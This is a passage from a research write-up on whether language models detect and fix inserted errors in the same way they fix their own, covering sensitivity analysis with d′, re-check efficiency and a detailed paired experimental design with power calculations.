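The review wasn't a pure test of reconsidering either, because models could open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code in 80% of its conversations, but did so before the review in only 4% of them. GPT-6.1 Sol had already read it in the first turn, so new reading is unlikely to explain its improvement. Also, the flaws were in the simulator, not in the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models catch their own errors.

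### Moved thresholds and lost sensitivity

Several experiments report enough to calculate d′ before and after a change that made a model more critical.

Yang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B review its BoolQ answers in two ways. When they simply asked the questions again, it changed 29.8% of its wrong answers and 14.0% of its right ones, and its final accuracy was 64.8%. When they told it to look for errors, it changed 62.3% of its wrong answers and 45.4% of its right ones, and its final accuracy was about 57.5%.

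In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their requirements. Half of the programs were correct, and half contained a known bug. Most models rejected more programs, both correct and buggy, when they had to explain any rejection and fix the program than when they gave only a verdict. The verdict still came first, so the models had no extra reasoning to draw on. The request for a fix was apparently enough to make them more critical.

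The table also includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol when Hwang and colleagues told it to check the simulator's code against the description of the system. In those results, a hit means the model chose the right design despite an unsound recommendation. HumanEval and MBPP are the sets of programming tasks.

| Model and task | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BoolQ | 30% → 62% | 14% → 45% | 0.55 → 0.43 |
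| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 91% → 95% | 26% → 34% | 2.03 → 2.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 93% → 95% | 59% → 62% | 1.29 → 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 83% → 94% | 57% → 84% | 0.77 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulator | 39% → 68% | 13% → 31% | 0.87 → 0.96 |

In every row the model caught more errors and rejected more correct work. For Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, d′ hardly changed, so the difference is a lower threshold for rejecting work. GPT-5.6 Sol also named the flaw much more often when told to inspect the code (166 of 174 responses, up from 112), but it was little better at telling whether the flaw mattered. Llama 3.1 8B may have lost some sensitivity, although with 164 programs of each kind the drop could be due to chance.

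GPT-5.6 Luna is the model most likely to have lost sensitivity. The instruction to inspect the code led it to reject eight more sound recommendations but make only five more correct choices on unsound ones. Its d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.6, but the 1.4 estimate is based on a single false alarm.

Some data can't settle the question because the models missed almost no errors, which makes d′ depend on a handful of cases. With the longer request, GPT-4o's rejections of correct MBPP programs rose from 36% to 88%, while it accepted almost none of the buggy ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which came with a detailed account of how an assistant had checked them. The account raised false alarms from 39% to 60%, and d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7. But the models caught all 285 errors with the account, so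 the 2.7 comes from a standard correction for perfect scores. The data do rule out a large loss of sensitivity.

Real differences in sensitivity are easier to find between tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 review its answers to logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. It repaired 74% of its wrong answers and broke none of its right ones. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, it repaired only 20% and broke 38%. A change in the threshold for doubting an answer can't by itself make both rates worse. The multiple-choice review included a separate written critique, which may have contributed, but those answers were also much harder to check. In *MatSciBench*, where checking takes much the same knowledge as solving, 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong came from the model finding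 a problem that didn't exist.

Dong and colleagues moved the threshold directly. Steering made a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model call a tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points. They also trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which moved their thresholds without significantly changing their sensitivity. Training on correct answers moved the threshold and also raised sensitivity. The task was deciding when to act, but correction training could also work by moving the threshold or raising sensitivity. The critique vector, which also increased Qwen3-4B's false alarms, may do some of both.

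To tell whether training made a model better at detecting errors or only more prone to doubt, researchers have to test it on correct material too. Yang and colleagues ran this test on models fine-tuned on both right and wrong first answers. These models repaired more wrong answers and kept more right ones than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and a change in the threshold for doubt can't explain both improvements.

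### Re-checks that change nothing

When a reasoning model doubts a step, it usually re-checks the step before revising it. If the step was correct and the re-check is sound, the doubt takes extra time but doesn't change the answer.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, using 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each model. More than 90% of these re-checks confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The extra text made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also re-checked more on easier problems, where there were fewer errors to find.

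*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar within the reasoning, where 85% to 95% of Qwen3-8B's re-checks only confirmed an earlier step.

Even a perfect checker will mostly confirm steps if most of them are right, so neither figure shows that the models check badly. Removing re-checks and seeing what is lost is a more informative test. Long and colleagues kept a record of a model's past re-checks and whether each had found an error. When the model began a new one, a program looked up similar past re-checks and, if those had found no errors, instructed the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% without reducing accuracy.

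Those re-checks were unnecessary for the model's own reasoning. But an attacker can put an error anywhere, including in a kind of step that the model almost always gets right. Because the program relies on a record of where the model itself tends to go wrong, it would have the model skip the check that might have caught that error.

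## How to test the two abilities separately

Most comparisons between inserted errors and a model's own errors have also varied the errors' difficulty, position or style. A small lab with one GPU and an open-weight model could vary these factors one at a time.

### Three factors, twelve conditions

The design crosses three factors: whether the wrong step comes from the tested model, another model or a program; whether it appears in the model's own turn or in the user's message; and whether it is a typical error or one that the experimenters chose because it misleads the model. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. The table shows how to obtain the wrong steps, each of which is then tested in both places.

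| Origin | Typical error | Error chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model | A wrong step it wrote while solving the problem | Of several wrong steps it writes at that point, the one it recovers from least often |
| Another model | A wrong step the other model writes when it continues from the same point | The same choice among the other model's wrong steps |
| A program | A wrong step drawn at random | The same choice among the program's wrong steps |

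Each source should supply the same number of candidates, because the worst of 20 errors will usually do more damage than the worst of three. After choosing an error, the laboratory should measure recovery again on new continuations, because the lowest of several noisy scores is low partly by chance. A model may write only one or two different wrong lines at a given point, so there will be fewer cases for the chosen errors than for the typical ones.

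Testing the effect of the label requires an extra control because, as Tsui acknowledges, moving an error into the user's message also changes whose turn it is to write. A further set of runs can separate these two changes by putting the partial solution either in a finished model turn or in the user's message, and ending both versions with the same request to continue it.

### Collecting the model's own errors

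1. Have the model solve several hundred problems 32 times each at its normal settings. Keep the problems it solves at least half the time, including those it always solves.
2. Pick solutions at random, whatever their final answers, and mark the first wrong step in each.
3. Cut the solution right after that step.
4. Have the model continue from the cut eight times, and record the share of right final answers.
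5. Put a matched inserted error in place of the wrong step, and have the model continue eight times from there.

The second step ignores final answers, so errors that the model made and then fixed stay in the data. Only the first error counts because, as *ProcessBench* (2024) points out, a later step can follow correctly from a wrong premise, and people may disagree about whether such a step is right.

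A program can mark the errors in long multiplication, and a language model can mark them in word problems if people check a sample. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol this way. A human inspector confirmed that all 180 solutions it had flagged contained an error. Of 30 solutions it had passed, 29 were sound and one was unclear. But a sample of 30 can't rule out errors in about a tenth of the solutions GPT-5.6 Sol passed. Any errors it missed would probably be subtle, and leaving them out would make the tested model look better at catching its own errors.

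A labeller may also check solutions more closely when they end in a wrong answer, so the labeller shouldn't see anything after the step being judged. To check for this bias, compare the original solutions with the new continuations. Both come from the same distribution after the error, so over many errors they should end correctly about equally often. If the original solutions did clearly worse, the labeller was finding errors mainly in failed solutions.

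### Finding a match for each error

Both versions use the same problem, have the error at the same step, and share all the text before the cut. This controls for difficulty, because the inserted error is at a step the model got wrong on its own. The two wrong steps should also be of the same type (such as a miscalculation or an invalid deduction), be about the same length, and lead to a wrong answer if the model follows them.

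To get another model's error, the laboratory can have that model continue from the same point until it writes a wrong step, and drop the pair if it hasn't done so after 100 attempts. A language model can also write errors on request. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 do this and told it to avoid words such as "mistake" and "wrong". Errors written on request need screening, because when Wu and colleagues tried this approach, the models often announced the error or wrote an implausible one.

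Errors that the tested model made in other solutions are a poor substitute for errors it makes at this point in the current one. In the blackmail scenarios of *Thought Branches*, 28% of sentences taken from the same model's other chains of thought had no effect on the text that followed, compared with 26% of sentences from other models and 11% of sentences the model generated at that point.

If an inserted error matches the model's own error in every respect, the two lines are identical and the model will treat them the same way. For example, suppose the model writes 9872 + 86380 = 86252 instead of 96252. An inserted result of 106252 is also off by 10,000, but it is one digit longer. The only wrong five-digit result off by 10,000 is 86252 itself. The experiment can therefore show which differences between the errors matter, but it can't detect an effect of an error's origin apart from its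 text.

Inserted errors and the model's own errors may differ in how much they surprise the model, so a test should record the probability the model assigns to each line. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models predict the next token more confidently when they read their own text than when they read another model's, partly because unexpected tokens make them less certain. If recovery from inserted errors falls as those errors become less surprising, surprise probably helps the model notice them. The paper found almost no gap in confidence in models with about 2 billion parameters and the largest gap at about 70 billion, so a result from a very small model might not hold for a larger one.

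The design leaves some problems unsolved:

- The text before the cut may already lean towards the model's own error, for example because the model has misread the question. An inserted error won't fit that text as well.
- Problems that the model usually solves contain few of its deeper misunderstandings. The laboratory can repeat the test on harder problems, but the model won't know how to fix many of those errors.
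- Some models can tell that a step isn't theirs. Wang and colleagues found that imitating examples of a model's own responses made inserted text harder for it to detect. The laboratory can also ask the model, in separate runs, whether it wrote the step.

### Correct steps as controls

Each pair also needs three versions without an error: the model's own correct step at the same point (taken from another attempt), a reworded copy of that step, and a correct step by the other model. Von Recum and colleagues used similar harmless changes.

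The versions with correct steps give the false alarm rate, so the laboratory can calculate d′ separately for steps of each origin. If the model objects to another model's correct steps nearly as often as to that model's wrong steps, it is reacting more to the unfamiliar text than to the errors.

### The estimate, with invented numbers

For pair i, let aᵢ be the share of continuations that reach the right answer after the inserted error, and bᵢ the share after the model's own error. The estimate is the average difference over n pairs:

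D = (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for paired comparisons like this one:

SE = √(Var(aᵢ − bᵢ) / n)

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory collects one pair from each of 200 problems and draws eight continuations of each version. The model recovers 61% of the time after inserted errors and 52% of the time after its own, so D is 9 points. The differences across the 200 pairs have a standard deviation of 30 points, so the standard error is 30/√200 ≈ 2.12 points. The 95% confidence interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 2.12, or from 4.8 to 13.2 points.

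To plan the number of pairs, Miller splits the variance into two parts. Let ω² be the variance of the true differences between pairs, and σ² the average variance from sampling a single continuation, which the example takes to be equal for both versions. With K continuations per version, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + 2σ²/K) / δ²

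In the example, ω² is 0.06 and σ² is 0.12. With K = 8, they combine to give 0.09, the square of the 0.30 above. The table shows what is needed to detect a 5-point difference.

| Continuations per version | Pairs needed | Continuations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 942 | 1,884 |
| 2 | 566 | 2,264 |
| 4 | 377 | 3,016 |
| 8 | 283 | 4,528 |
| 16 | 236 | 7,552 |

Labelling errors takes human time, while continuations take only computing time, so eight continuations per error is a sensible choice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many benchmarks and found that sampling answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so repeated sampling tends to help in practice too. Pairing matters even more, because the laboratory would need about 870 errors of each kind, instead of 283 pairs, if the two kinds came from unrelated problems.

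Sampling eight continuations for each of 300 pairs in all 12 conditions gives 28,800 continuations. If each is 2,000 tokens long, a GPU that produces 3,000 tokens per second would need a little over five hours to generate them, not counting the controls and the search for misleading errors.

If some problems contribute several errors, the standard error must account for the similarity between errors from the same problem. Miller found that this adjustment can triple the standard error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons.

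Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two rates are equal. To test that, the laboratory needs an equivalence test, one of the tools that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models. The laboratory might decide beforehand that differences under 5 points don't matter, then treat the rates as equal only if the 90% confidence interval lay entirely between −5 and +5. In the example, about 310 pairs would give an 80% chance of passing this test if the true difference were zero.

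The same paper also uses a null test, which compares two samples from one model. Here, the laboratory could randomly split the continuations after the model's own errors into two halves and check that D is close to zero.

### Errors with a known fix

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't notice the error or because it can't fix it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) separated these two cases for agents that use software tools, for example to change a customer's phone plan.

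Dokme and colleagues had ten open-weight models attempt 487 tasks. A program searched the recordings for harmful changes, and a fixed procedure selected 129 errors without regard to how any model later recovered. The researchers then restored the situation right after each error and had 12 models continue from it. The models received either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan.

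Before testing any model, the researchers also tried to determine whether each error could be fixed. They carried out a working fix for 57 errors and found from the software's code that 15 others could not be fixed. The remaining 57 were unknown. The table shows how much fixability matters for GPT-6.1 Sol, which attempted 75 of the errors, including 37 with a known fix. A full recovery means the model corrected the error, finished the task without damaging anything else and, if there was a user, told the user about the error. The rows without a plan average the other three conditions.

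| Errors | Help | Corrected | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | No plan | 23% | 16% |
| All 75 | Repair plan | 43% | 27% |
| 37 with a known fix | No plan | 43% | 32% |
| 37 with a known fix | Repair plan | 81% | 54% |

On the full set, GPT-6.1 Sol seems to leave most errors uncorrected even with a plan, but it corrected four fifths of those with a known fix. Most other models did badly even on these 37 errors. Nine of the 12 models corrected none of them without a plan, and six fully recovered less than 10% of the time with one. Twelve of the 57 errors with a known fix were not corrected by any model. The errors with a known fix were also simpler than the rest, and a model may not have had the information to find the fix.

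Most of the continuations started from another model's error, so *SecondChance* doesn't compare a model's own errors with other errors. But its control can also be used for reasoning. Before testing recovery, the laboratory can go back to the point just before the error and have the model write the step 20 times. If at least five attempts are right, the laboratory counts the error as fixable. It analyses the other errors separately. Passing this control shows that the model can do the step when it hasn't seen the error, though it may still fail when it has.

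The four levels of help can also be used to find where the two abilities differ. If a model recovers equally well from inserted errors and its own once it knows the location, the difference probably lies in noticing or finding the error. In *SecondChance*, most models barely improved when given a notice or the error's location but did improve when given a plan, so repair seems to have been a large part of their difficulty.

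Scoring only the final result can mislead as well. In one of the three task sets, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. A test of reasoning should therefore record both the final answer and whether the model corrected the original error.

### Testing the three meanings of "same skill"

**Correlation.** The laboratory can measure recovery from both kinds of error in many models, and general ability G as accuracy on separate problems. If r_OI is the correlation between recovery from own errors and recovery from inserted ones, the correlation after removing general ability is

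r_OI·G = (r_OI − r_OG · r_IG) / √((1 − r_OG²)(1 − r_IG²))

In an invented example, the two recovery rates correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.80 and 0.75 with ability. Their correlation after controlling for ability is then only 0.25. With 14 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.70, which is too wide to be of almost any use. Detecting a true value of 0.5 reliably would take about 31 models, and models trained on the same teacher's outputs shouldn't count as independent. A small laboratory will learn more from the other two tests.

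To test whether the two abilities share a mechanism, researchers can build one steering vector from the difference in activations between successful and failed recoveries after inserted errors, and another in the same way from the model's own errors. They then add and subtract each vector on new errors of both kinds, with a random vector of the same length as a control. Testing the vectors on correct steps as well shows whether a vector only makes the model more likely to call any step wrong.

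If one vector changes recovery only from inserted errors, the reason may be that the model's own errors are harder to fix. The evidence for separate mechanisms would be much stronger if the other vector changed recovery only from the model's own errors.

To test whether training on one kind of error helps with the other, researchers can train one copy of the model on inserted errors, one on its own errors (collected again as it improves), and one on correct solutions to the same problems. They then test all three on both kinds of error and on steps that are correct. The copy trained on correct solutions shows how much of any gain comes from better problem solving. Each kind of training needs several runs to allow for chance.

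The experiment with scripted corrections by Wu et al. supplies one row of this matrix. The laboratory needs two tests for the own-error column. The first uses a fixed set of the original model's errors, so that every copy gets the same task. He et al. chose their set independently of the teacher used in training, so agreeing with the teacher gave no advantage. The second test uses each copy's current errors, because a trained copy may no longer make the old ones. The laboratory should collect these errors and calculate D for them.

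### Results that would favour each answer

The laboratory should write down its predictions before the first run. The table applies to errors the model has shown it can fix, and "equal" means the difference passes the equivalence test. The second row repeats the main comparison with the word "Wait" added after both kinds of error.

| Measurement | One skill | Two separate skills | One capacity with different triggers |
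|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from matched errors | Equal | Different | Different |
| The same, with "Wait" added | Equal | Still different | Equal |
| Own turn and user's message | Equal | No clear prediction | Different, but less so with "Wait" |
| Correlation after removing ability | High | Near zero | Higher with "Wait" than without |
| Steering vectors | Each helps with both kinds | Each helps mainly with its own kind | Each helps with both, mostly by causing more re-checks |
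| Training | Gains transfer both ways | Little transfer either way | Gains transfer both ways once "Wait" is added |

A difference in the first row doesn't establish two skills, because a single checker might also catch unlikely lines more easily. The steering and training results are better evidence of whether there is one checker or two. If those results conflict, or if an interval is too wide to show either equality or a difference, the laboratory should report a mixed result instead of choosing the nearest column.

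"Wait" also needs testing on correct steps. If it equalizes the two recovery rates only by making the model reject nearly everything, the second row is weak evidence about whether the two abilities share a capacity.

### Models that don't allow prefilling

The full design requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which many closed models don't allow. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accept prefilled text on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. For closed models whose hidden reasoning they couldn't prefill, they opened a reasoning block in the visible reply instead. They acknowledge that this isn't equivalent to prefilling the hidden reasoning, so this test may not show how a model treats errors in its real chain of thought.

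Many services let users supply earlier turns of a conversation. A laboratory can put the partial solution in one of those turns and ask the model to continue. It can then compare the effects of different labels, and compare inserted errors with the model's own visible ones. The laboratory should inspect the raw requests, because software can add traces to them. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a tool had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them when judging who had written the text.

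Agent tasks avoid part of the problem because the error is in the recorded actions and the state of the software. Dokme and colleagues could test GPT-6.1 Sol through an ordinary interface without access to its hidden reasoning, and their reported API costs for all experiments total about $191. But an outside laboratory would need the developer's help to compare errors inside a closed model's hidden reasoning.
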